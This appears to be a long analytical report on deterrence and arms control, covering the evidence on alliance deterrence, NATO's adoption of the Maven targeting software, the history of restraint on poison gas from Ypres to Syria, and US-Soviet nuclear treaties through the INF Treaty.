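NATO's members also trained together under a joint command. Research by the political scientist Ashley Leeds suggests that pacts providing for military coordination in peacetime deterred better, as did pacts between states with similar foreign policies, according to Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). Troops abroad may alarm a rival as well as deter it, though, and *Being There*, a paper on such deployments, notes a lack of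 systematic evidence on which effect is stronger.

Nuclear weapons were the biggest difference from 1914. The French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York for Paris, and France built its own nuclear force. But a nuclear war would have done so much damage to the Soviet Union that even a small chance of American retaliation should have deterred its leaders. No government in 1914 faced a loss so large and so easy to foresee.

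Entrapment was also less likely because the United States was so much stronger than its allies that it could refuse to follow any single European one, whereas Germany felt that it could not do without Austria-Hungary. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, the United States used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw. When Turkey shot down a Russian warplane near the Syrian border in 2015, its allies declared their solidarity but called for calm, and no wider fighting followed. Grey had failed to make clear who would fight on which side. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that America's alliances keep the peace partly by making this clear and partly by managing rivalries between members.

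However, Moscow may never have intended to invade. The Soviet Union also did not invade Sweden, which joined NATO only in 2024. Events since the Cold War are stronger evidence. Russia invaded two countries outside NATO, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. It has not invaded Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which had also been part of the Soviet Union but joined NATO in 2004. This comparison is still imperfect, because the Baltic states joined while Russia was relatively weak, and NATO is reluctant to admit countries with unresolved territorial conflicts.

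Extending a pact can be risky. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, but it set no date. This gave Russia a reason to act before Georgia joined, and gave Georgia no protection in the meantime. Russia and Georgia went to war four months later, though their conflict over Georgia's breakaway regions was much older.

Membership also offers less protection against small attacks. When about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Poland and its allies shot some down and consulted one another, but they did not treat the incursion as an attack on them all.

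### Do defence pacts usually deter?

The best-known evidence that defence pacts deter comes from Leeds, whose 2003 study of the years 1816 to 1944, summarised by Benson, found that outsiders were less likely to start a conflict with a state that had defensive allies. Offensive pacts and promises of neutrality were associated with more conflict. Jesse Johnson and Leeds later extended the period to 2001 and found that states with defence pacts suffered fewer attacks and were no more likely to attack others, according to Rice University's summary, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The second finding suggests that allies do not usually become reckless in the way Austria-Hungary did.

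Johnson and Leeds left out secret pacts and pacts that would not apply against a particular attacker, as Williams explains in the textbook chapter *Alliances and War*. Williams ran a simpler test without these exclusions on data for 1816 to 2014 and found no significant effect in either direction. Williams considers the question unsettled and cites Choi's *Do Alliances Deter War?* (2025) as a recent attempt to resolve it.

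In *Do Alliances Really Deter* (2015), Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers compared how often states fought before and after forming an alliance, using ten-year periods with the alliance formed in the fifth year. Before 1945, new alliances were followed by more armed disputes and more wars, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015). After 1945, they were followed by fewer disputes but no fewer wars. The pre-1945 pattern fits the "steps-to-war" theory, in which an alliance alarms rivals, who respond with alliances and weapons of their own.

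Leeds and Johnson (2017) replied in *Theory, data, and deterrence* that their result survived many of these changes in method. They thought the one change that mattered might suit a test of the steps-to-war theory, but not a test of deterrence. Both sides could be right, because a pact may alarm a rival when the allies sign it and still deter that rival for the next thirty years.

Morrow (2017), in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, used a formal model to work out which cases could distinguish deterrence from provocation, then reanalysed the data used by both camps in the debate. Pacts seemed to deter where the two sides had a recent history of conflict or alliances, and to provoke only where they had none. One plausible reason is that old rivals already distrust each other, so a pact adds strength without adding much suspicion. NATO would fit this explanation, since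 its founders signed the treaty during the Soviet blockade of Berlin.

The content of a pact may matter even more. Benson sorted alliances from 1816 to 2000 by whether they aimed to deter an adversary or to force it to do something, and by what would oblige the allies to fight:

| What the allies promised | Example | Relationship with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Help in any war, including one that a member starts | Germany and Italy, 1939 | Members 249% more likely to start a conflict |
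| Force if an adversary refuses a specific demand | Britain and France against the Netherlands, 1832 | No clear relationship |
| Help only if an adversary attacks | The standard defence pact | Outsiders 18% less likely to start a conflict |
| Help against a threat, even before an attack | Britain and Poland, 1939 | Can increase violent conflict |
| Possible help, at each ally's discretion | United States and Taiwan, 1954 | No deterrence of violent conflict |

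The pacts in the top row made up only about a tenth of the total, but the blank cheque of 1914 was much like them. Germany's written promise to Austria-Hungary covered only a Russian attack. In July, while Austria-Hungary was trying to force Serbia to submit, Germany widened the promise to cover almost anything. In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) also expected unconditional promises to make allies more aggressive.

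NATO's treaty most closely resembles the pacts in the bottom row, which on average deterred no violent conflict. That makes it likelier that American troops and nuclear weapons did most of the deterring and that the treaty's wording added little. Weak states with standard defence pacts did better when a major power protected them, and attackers then rarely used violence against them.

### Why the statistics cannot settle it

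States do not join alliances at random, and this makes all these results hard to interpret. Suppose that there are 100 threatened states and 100 safe ones, and that a defence pact cuts any state's yearly risk of attack by 40%. Threatened states want allies more, so 80 of them sign a pact, while only 20 of the safe states do:

| | Yearly risk with a pact | Yearly risk without a pact |
|---|---|---|
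| Threatened states | 6% (80 states) | 10% (20 states) |
| Safe states | 0.6% (20 states) | 1% (80 states) |
| Average | 4.9% | 2.8% |

Pacts protect every state that signs one, yet states with pacts suffer attacks almost twice as often as states without them. Governments often look for allies when they expect trouble, so comparing the same state before and after it signs does not remove the problem. Kenwick and colleagues tried to correct for this but accepted that they could not show cause and effect.

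The bias can also make alliances look more effective than they are. A strong state may prefer allies it will never have to fight for, and the pact then seems to have kept them safe. A pact also seems to have deterred a neighbour that never meant to attack.

Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, tried to deal with this by modelling together whether a state has a relevant defence pact and whether another state starts a dispute with it. The method requires a variable that affects a state's search for allies but does not otherwise affect its risk of attack. Campbell used infant mortality, on the theory that a government under pressure to spend more on its people will save on defence by finding allies. With this correction, the deterrent effect was no longer statistically significant. Only one of Campbell's 19 versions of the model showed that pacts deter.

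Infant mortality is a questionable choice because it is also high in badly governed states, which may tempt attackers for other reasons. Campbell controls for income and recent civil war, but those controls may not account for all of these other reasons.

Campbell's main comparison, in which the reduction in risk falls from 20% to 1.6%, is also doubtful. The 20% is a share of the original risk, whereas Campbell defines the 1.6% as a difference between two probabilities. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, count only 0.003 to 0.006 armed disputes per pair of states. That is a risk of well under 1%, so a pact could hardly lower it by 1.6 percentage points. A better reading of Campbell's result is that the data cannot show whether the deterrent effect is modest or absent.

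### Do allies keep their promises?

An attacker has to guess whether the victim's allies will fight. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over the past two centuries. The share was lower after 1945, especially for alliances with more than two members, though Chiba and colleagues attribute the lower figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

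The average alliance is probably more reliable than this, because attackers prefer victims whose allies look weak or unwilling. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm, with a 95% chance that the allies fight, and 20 are shaky, with a 35% chance. If all 100 were tested, allies would keep 83% of their promises on average. But if attackers test as many shaky alliances as firm ones, allies would keep only 65% of the promises that are tested, and the historical record would reflect that lower rate.

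Even a two-thirds chance is enough to deter an attacker with a lot to lose, but it falls just short of the 71% needed in the earlier example, where the attacker risks little, perhaps because it has sent machines. Cheaper autonomous weapons could therefore weaken ordinary alliances before they weaken nuclear deterrence.

### Alliances or trade?

Alliances have become much more common and more durable since the Second World War, while wars between states have become rarer. Jackson and Nei give the figures:

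| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% (1816–1950) | 95% (from 1950) |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |

Wars per pair of countries fell even more steeply, by over 90%, but that figure is less informative because many of the new pairs are too far apart to fight. The number of countries rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, which raised the number of pairs from 253 to 18,336.

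Jackson and Nei doubt that alliances alone explain the change. In their model, a network of alliances is stable only if no country can be defeated by an attacker and its allies, no new alliance would make such an attack possible, and every existing alliance is necessary for some country's safety. With three equally strong countries, two can always defeat one. If none of them are allies, any two can gain by joining forces against the third. If all three are allies, two of them can still turn on the third. No arrangement is stable, and Jackson and Nei prove that the same problem arises for any number of countries, whatever their military strength.

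Trade can solve this problem in the model. Countries keep alliances they do not strictly need for defence because those alliances also bring trade, and the extra allies deter attackers. A country also gains less from attacking a trading partner. Jackson and Nei find support for this in the historical data, where countries that traded heavily with their allies fought fewer wars.

Jackson and Nei also consider nuclear weapons. If every country had them, the model could produce peace without trade, but no country would need allies. In reality, few countries have nuclear weapons and most have many allies, so they conclude that trade is a big part of the explanation.

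That is a reasonable argument against relying on nuclear weapons alone, but it does not show that trade was the main cause of peace. Peace may have encouraged trade just as much. Trade per person grew by more than a third in each decade from 1881 to 1913, and the First World War followed. Jackson and Nei respond that trade ties were not yet strong enough, but this is hard to test without saying beforehand how strong they need to be. Choi (2024), in *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, also found no sign that trade with a country's allies made war against that country less likely.

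### NATO and military AI

An alliance could restrain military AI by setting common rules for its members. In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability means, among other things, that people can detect when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to help turn the principles into practical standards. But the principles do not ban any weapon or require a person to approve each strike, and a member that ignores them faces no penalty.

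NATO has moved faster in buying AI. In March 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the purchase took six months, making it one of the quickest in NATO's history, and that nine member countries were already using Maven. By 22 June 2026 NATO could use it on classified networks for exercises and real missions, according to Rozouvan's later report, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

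Maven handles much of the preparation for a strike, though it is not an autonomous weapon. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, told Politico that it can identify targets in satellite images, recommend weapons, estimate how much ammunition a strike needs and order replacements. He also said that Palantir had no real competitor, according to the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026), which relayed the interview. Kort.news reported in *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026) that the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey worries about the system's speed, citing the 5,000 targets hit in 96 hours during the attack on Iran. That is about one target every 70 seconds, which leaves little time for careful review unless many people share the work.

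So far, NATO has done more to spread military AI than to restrain it. Allies that want to fight together need to share data and plans, so each new user of a system gives the others a reason to adopt it. NATO chose Palantir's Maven even though its members were arguing over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance, as Breaking Defense noted in *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Poland signed a contract for its own version on 30 November 2026, as Adamowski reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

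European doubts about Palantir have not extended to the technology itself. France recently stopped using the company's software in its intelligence service, and the Netherlands is still evaluating Maven, according to Kort.news. But in July 2026 French and German officials announced plans for a European digital system that would reduce dependence on Palantir. If they succeed, Europe will have a second supplier and probably more military AI.

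A shared system gives NATO one practical way to impose restraint. Its members could agree that Maven must record who approved each target and on what evidence, and the same software could apply that rule across the alliance. The rule would slow them somewhat, and Russia would not have to follow it, but NATO could still accept it to avoid hitting the wrong targets or starting a war by mistake.

The larger danger resembles the mobilisation race of 1914, when German generals feared that even a day's delay would ruin their plan. If two armed forces each believed that the other could use AI to find and destroy its missiles within hours, their leaders would feel they had even less time. Allies could reduce that pressure by keeping forces that can survive a first attack, as nuclear powers did with submarines, but faster targeting software does not provide such forces.

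## Poison gas, treaty bans and the fear of retaliation

States use nuclear deterrence and alliances to avoid war altogether, but they have mostly tried to keep poison gas out of wars they were already fighting. Governments first banned gas shells in 1899, used gas on a huge scale from 1915 and banned it again in 1925. From 1939 to 1945 Britain and Germany fought each other without using gas in battle, though both had plenty of it. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason, but restraint was easier because few commanders wanted to use gas in the first place. Several countries used gas against enemies who could not retaliate, regardless of the treaties they had signed.

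### A ban that failed

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, banned the use of projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread poisonous gas. It applied only in wars between its parties, and it ceased to apply if a country outside the agreement joined the fighting. No army had such a projectile at the time. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it hardly mattered.

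Germany fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian lines in January 1915, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders and let the wind carry 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches. The cloud killed at least 1,000 people and injured 4,000, according to Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare*. Because the chlorine came from cylinders, Germany could argue that a ban on projectiles did not cover it. German officials also said that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces.

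Fear of retaliation did not stop Germany either. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, and its commanders doubted that their enemies could soon retaliate in kind. Britain used gas five months later at Loos, where some of it drifted back over British troops. But the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west, toward the German lines, so gas suited Germany's enemies better.

By then a threat to use gas could achieve little, because both sides were already using it and better masks were making it more bearable. Gas was also cheap, and one British inventor promised to cut the cost of killing Germans to sixteen shillings each, according to *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*. Jones notes in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (2015) that gas killed or injured an estimated half a million people during the war.

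### A promise not to go first

The next ban came out of a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The United States proposed to prohibit exports of poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them at the mercy of countries that could make the gas themselves. The delegates agreed to prohibit the use of gas instead, and added bacteriological weapons at Poland's request.

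The resulting Geneva Protocol worked like a contract, as Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026). Each party was bound only toward the other parties. Many governments also declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy or its allies used gas first, so in effect they had promised only not to be the first to use it. The Protocol still allowed them to make and store gas.

This did little to disarm countries, but it suited deterrence well because they could legally keep the stocks they needed to retaliate. There was also hardly any need for inspectors, since soldiers would soon recognize a large gas attack.

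Public fear did much to bring about the Protocol, and supporters of gas warfare caused some of that fear. Price and Tannenwald describe how these supporters and the chemical industry in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding. This frightened the public so much that it strengthened the case for a ban. In the United States, they still had enough influence to help block ratification in the Senate, and the country did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

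Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Ethiopia had no gas of its own, and the League of Nations responded to Italy's invasion with limited sanctions that did not stop the attacks. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Many Europeans concluded that gas would be used on them next.

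### Why Britain and Germany held back

When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but each prepared for the other to break its promise. By mid-1945 the United States had produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany 70,000 and Britain 40,000, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985).

The best evidence that leaders feared retaliation comes from records of their private discussions. In 1944, after German V-1 flying bombs began to hit Britain, Churchill asked his military advisers for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether to drench German cities with gas. He thought it absurd to consider morality in the decision. The advisers answered that using gas would take aircraft away from more effective bombing, would not decide the war and would probably bring devastating retaliation. Churchill was unconvinced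 but gave way. After heavy American losses at Tarawa in 1943, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas in the Pacific. An army planner refused because Germany might then use gas against the coming landings in France.

German leaders had similar worries. In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run Germany's nerve-gas programme. Hitler believed that only Germany had the nerve agent tabun. Ambros testified at Nuremberg, in a transcript reproduced by the Mazal Library, that he told Hitler other countries probably knew of it too. In the continuation of the transcript on PHDN, Ambros added that they could soon make far more of it than Germany. He also said that he and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, resisted another push for gas in August 1944.

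Ambros was on trial and had every reason to claim that he had urged restraint, though the court accepted that he had helped to dissuade Hitler. The Allies knew nothing about tabun, according to research by the chemist Frank Dinan described in HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, and Dinan suspects that Ambros lied to Hitler. If Dinan is right, Germany was deterred partly by a weapon its enemies did not have. The Allies could still have retaliated with mustard gas, and the German army was badly exposed because it relied on horses, which were hard to protect. Hermann Göring gave this as a reason for restraint, according to Iddon's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*.

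Leaders' personal aversion to gas explains much less. Roosevelt seems to have sincerely opposed gas, but Churchill did not. Hitler was gassed in 1918, and some writers think this put him off using gas in battle. But his government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers, so he plainly had no moral objection to killing with gas.

### Why fear was enough for gas but not for bombing

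Britain and Germany also feared air raids on their cities, and at first they held back from those too. That restraint ended within weeks of the stray German raid on London in August 1940, so fear of retaliation alone cannot explain why they held back from using gas.

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compares how both sides reacted to accidents. In 1939 Polish mustard gas killed several German soldiers at Jaslo, and the German army chose to believe that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas killed many sailors and townspeople. The Allies first tried to hide the disaster, then prepared a statement that it was an accident and that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons,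 and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and his counterpart believed him.

Legro argues that each armed service looked for reasons to fight the way it preferred. British air commanders had built their service around bombing and were eager to attack Germany, so they had little interest in treating the raid on London as a mistake. Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and German plans depended on fast-moving tanks, which gas would have slowed.

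Fear and dislike are hard to separate in these cases. General Halder stopped German propaganda about Jaslo apparently because he feared starting a gas war. Britain at first ignored Japan's use of gas in China because India was vulnerable to a gas attack. But British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger, and that refusal fits Legro's explanation better.

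The armies were also poorly prepared. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for use when the war began, and that raw materials later ran short. This may explain why Germany did not use gas in 1939, but it explains less about 1944, when Germany had thousands of tons of tabun in bombs and shells. It also doesn't explain why armies that expected a gas war had prepared so badly for one. Price and Tannenwald credit the treaty and the public disgust behind it with keeping gas from becoming an ordinary weapon.

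The ban was also easy to understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a simple rule such as "no gas" lasts better because each side knows what the other expects. Bombing had no rule this simple. Air forces could lawfully bomb a factory or an oil refinery, and a small navigation error could put the bombs on a city.

### When the enemy could not retaliate

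The United States had much less reason to fear retaliation from Japan, which had produced only 7,500 tons of chemical agents and had lost control of the air. Price and Tannenwald treat American restraint there as evidence that deterrence alone does not explain why countries avoided gas. But until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific risked German retaliation in Europe, so the United States had little to fear only in about the last three months of the war.

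During those months, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wanted to use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and bunkers. Army planners expected Japan to retaliate only on a small scale, mainly against Chinese and other Asian civilians. Admiral Leahy objected that Roosevelt had promised never to use gas first. There is no record that Marshall took the idea to President Truman before the war ended in August. Nearly 40% of Americans had come to support using gas, so the United States might have used it in a long invasion of Japan.

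Even so, most Americans distinguished between starting a gas war and responding to one. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii in which 24% supported using gas first and another 67% would have used it only in retaliation.

The formula for when an attack is worthwhile can show how fear and disapproval work together. Let G be what gas would add to an army's other weapons, L the loss if the enemy retaliates, and N the penalty for breaking the ban, such as lost support at home and abroad. The user suffers N whether or not the enemy retaliates. Using gas is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below (G − N)/(G + L).

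Suppose that L is 40 and N is 3. If gas would add 10, it is worth using only when the chance of retaliation is below 14%, so an army will use it against an enemy that cannot retaliate but hold back if it expects retaliation. If gas would add only 2, it is not worth using even against an enemy that cannot retaliate. Disapproval can therefore be enough to stop an army that would gain little from gas, but an army that would gain a lot will hold back only if it also fears something else, such as retaliation.

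The main cases mostly fit this pattern:

| Case | Did a treaty forbid first use? | Could the other side reply with gas? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against Britain and France, 1915 | Yes, with loopholes | Not for five months | Mass use |
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Repeated use |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Japan had not ratified the Protocol | Hardly | Repeated use |
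| Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No deliberate use in battle |
| United States against Japan, May–August 1945 | The US had not ratified the Protocol | Hardly | No use |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Yes | Not at first | Mass use |

The table leaves out the many wars in which nobody used gas even though the enemy could not have replied in kind. Price and Tannenwald mention Korea and French Indochina, among others. These wars suggest that disapproval of gas, or doubts about whether it was worth the trouble, did much to prevent its use even without a threat of retaliation. A statistical study by Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar also gave more credit to the norm against gas than to deterrence, but *Gas, Norms, and Statistics* found problems with the study's data and its treatment of other explanations.

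The norm against poison gas did little to restrain Iraq when it thought it might lose its war with Iran. Iraq used mustard gas and tabun against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish minority, and killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. UN experts confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons, but there was little international outcry, and Iran started its own chemical weapons programme, according to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*. Iraq still felt a need to hide its use of these weapons, and did not admit it until the last year of the war.

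### Inspectors replace retaliation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, went much further than the Geneva Protocol. Its parties may not make, keep or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so they gave up the right to reply to gas with gas. This was easier after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia had large, ageing stocks that they no longer thought they needed. The convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

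Because parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can no longer retaliate in kind, they need to know that others have disarmed. Each must declare its weapons and the factories that made them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors check the stocks against these declarations, seal them and watch their destruction. They also inspect civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, with the tightest limits on those that have few peaceful uses.

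If a party suspects another of cheating, it can demand an inspection of any site at short notice. The OPCW's governing council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it. No party has demanded such an inspection, perhaps partly because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

Eight countries declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors have confirmed that all of it was destroyed. The original deadline was 2007, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 108 years after the gas attack at Ypres.

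Inspectors can only count what a government shows them or what they find themselves. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

### What happened in Syria

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Within weeks, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of them, and an international mission shipped them out by June 2014, during the civil war. The threat of air strikes made Syria accept the treaty, which gave the United States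 a way to remove weapons that it could not have removed by bombing.

But Syria kept some of its capability. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found that government forces dropped chlorine on several towns in 2014 and 2015, and that the government was responsible for a sarin attack that killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Chlorine is so widely used in water treatment and industry that inspectors could not have removed it from the country.

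Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in November 2017. The United States struck a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later, after a chemical attack in Douma, Britain and France joined it in further strikes. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after Ghouta. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites linked to the old chemical programme, far more than his government had declared.

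Assad's opponents could not retaliate with gas of their own, so only outsiders could punish him. The threat of punishment worked best in 2013, when Assad had reason to fear a large attack. The later strikes were limited and came after people had died.

### Weapons that victims cannot answer

A state that used autonomous weapons against an enemy without them would have little fear of retaliation in kind, much like Italy when it used gas in Ethiopia. Its promise not to use them would then depend on outside punishment or its own reluctance. Reluctance did a great deal to limit the use of gas because armies found it awkward to use and had other ways to kill. Many armies want more AI, so the military gain from using it is likely to be larger, and disapproval alone will restrain them less.

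Gas also leaves traces in soil and in the bodies of its victims, whereas the use of AI is hard to detect from outside. In this respect, a rule against autonomous weapons would resemble the failed limits on bombing more than the rule against gas.

Cheap drones may soon let many victims of attack retaliate in kind, but the fighting after Ypres suggests that this may not produce restraint. Britain could retaliate only after gas was already in use in the First World War, and both sides went on using it until the end. In 1939 Britain and Germany could each retaliate from the start, and each had something to lose by going first. To restrain autonomous weapons in the same way, states would need to agree on a limit before the weapons were in routine use, and each would need something to lose by breaking it.

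## US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control, 1963 to 2026

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to put them under international control, but the offer failed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two modest agreements within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but they took almost ten years to limit their long-range missiles and 25 to abolish a whole class of nuclear missile. The treaties made each side's forces easier to predict and later helped shrink them, though they probably did less to prevent war than the fear of retaliation. The last treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and ten months later nobody was negotiating a replacement.

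### An early offer and a late fright

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its handful of bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto.

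Each position made sense to a government that distrusted the other. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs for some years and would never lose the knowledge of how to build them. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing this. Only the Soviet Union had reason to fear the other side's bombs, and it responded by developing its own, which it tested in August 1949.

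The two countries came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, after an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 27 October, the day a Soviet crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the island, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The destroyers' crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and an officer aboard it later said that the captain had wanted to fire the torpedo. The next day, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

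During the Cuban missile crisis, one letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev broadcast his final reply on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct "hotline". They chose teleprinters over telephones so that nobody would misunderstand a hasty remark. The link was cheap, and neither side had to give up any weapons for it. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain why American warplanes had taken off from a carrier in the Mediterranean.

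The Partial Test Ban followed in August 1963. Talks on a complete ban had begun in 1958 but had stalled over inspections, which were at issue because an underground nuclear test can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments agreed to leave out underground tests and ban only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Because this treaty required no inspections, negotiators in Moscow finished it in under two weeks. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed parents around the world, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons. Most of the nuclear tests ever carried out came after the treaty, nearly all of them underground.

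Fear from the crisis also contributed to a Soviet arms buildup. Soviet leaders concluded that they had backed down because they were weaker, and they increased their intercontinental missiles from a few dozen in 1962 to about 1,500 in 1972.

### Treaties that satellites could check

The main agreements that followed grew more intrusive over time:

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | From first formal talks to signature |
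|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests above ground, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | Almost 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors in countries without the bomb | About 3 years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | 2½ years |
| SALT I, 1972 | The number of missile launchers, for five years | Satellites | 2½ years |
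| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers each | Satellites and some shared data | 6½ years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Satellites, data and inspections | 6 years |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Satellites, data, inspections and signals from test flights | 9 years |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Much the same methods, with fewer inspections | 1 year |

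The Non-Proliferation Treaty placed heavier obligations on other countries than on the superpowers. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear plants. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do, and four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) are outside the treaty. The five recognised powers have kept their promise less well. A conference to review the treaty ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

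Talks on limiting the superpowers' own arsenals were about to start in 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the first session was delayed until November 1969. The agreements reached in May 1972 included a treaty limiting missile defences, the ABM Treaty. A shield that could stop 100 warheads would not protect a country from an attack with 2,000, but it might stop the 100 that survived a surprise attack on its rival's bases. A country with a shield might therefore be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. To prevent this, the treaty allowed each side only two defended sites, later cut to one, with 100 interceptors at each.

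SALT I, signed on the same day, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It did not limit warheads, because satellite images showed silos and submarines but not how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone. Both countries could still fit several warheads to each missile, and their number of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. SALT II would have limited missiles with multiple warheads, but the US Senate never approved it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

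### Inspectors at the factory gate

For decades the Soviet Union regarded inspection as legalized spying. That changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe and the American missiles that NATO had deployed in response. Inspectors from each country counted the other's missiles, watched their destruction and returned at short notice to look for hidden ones. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

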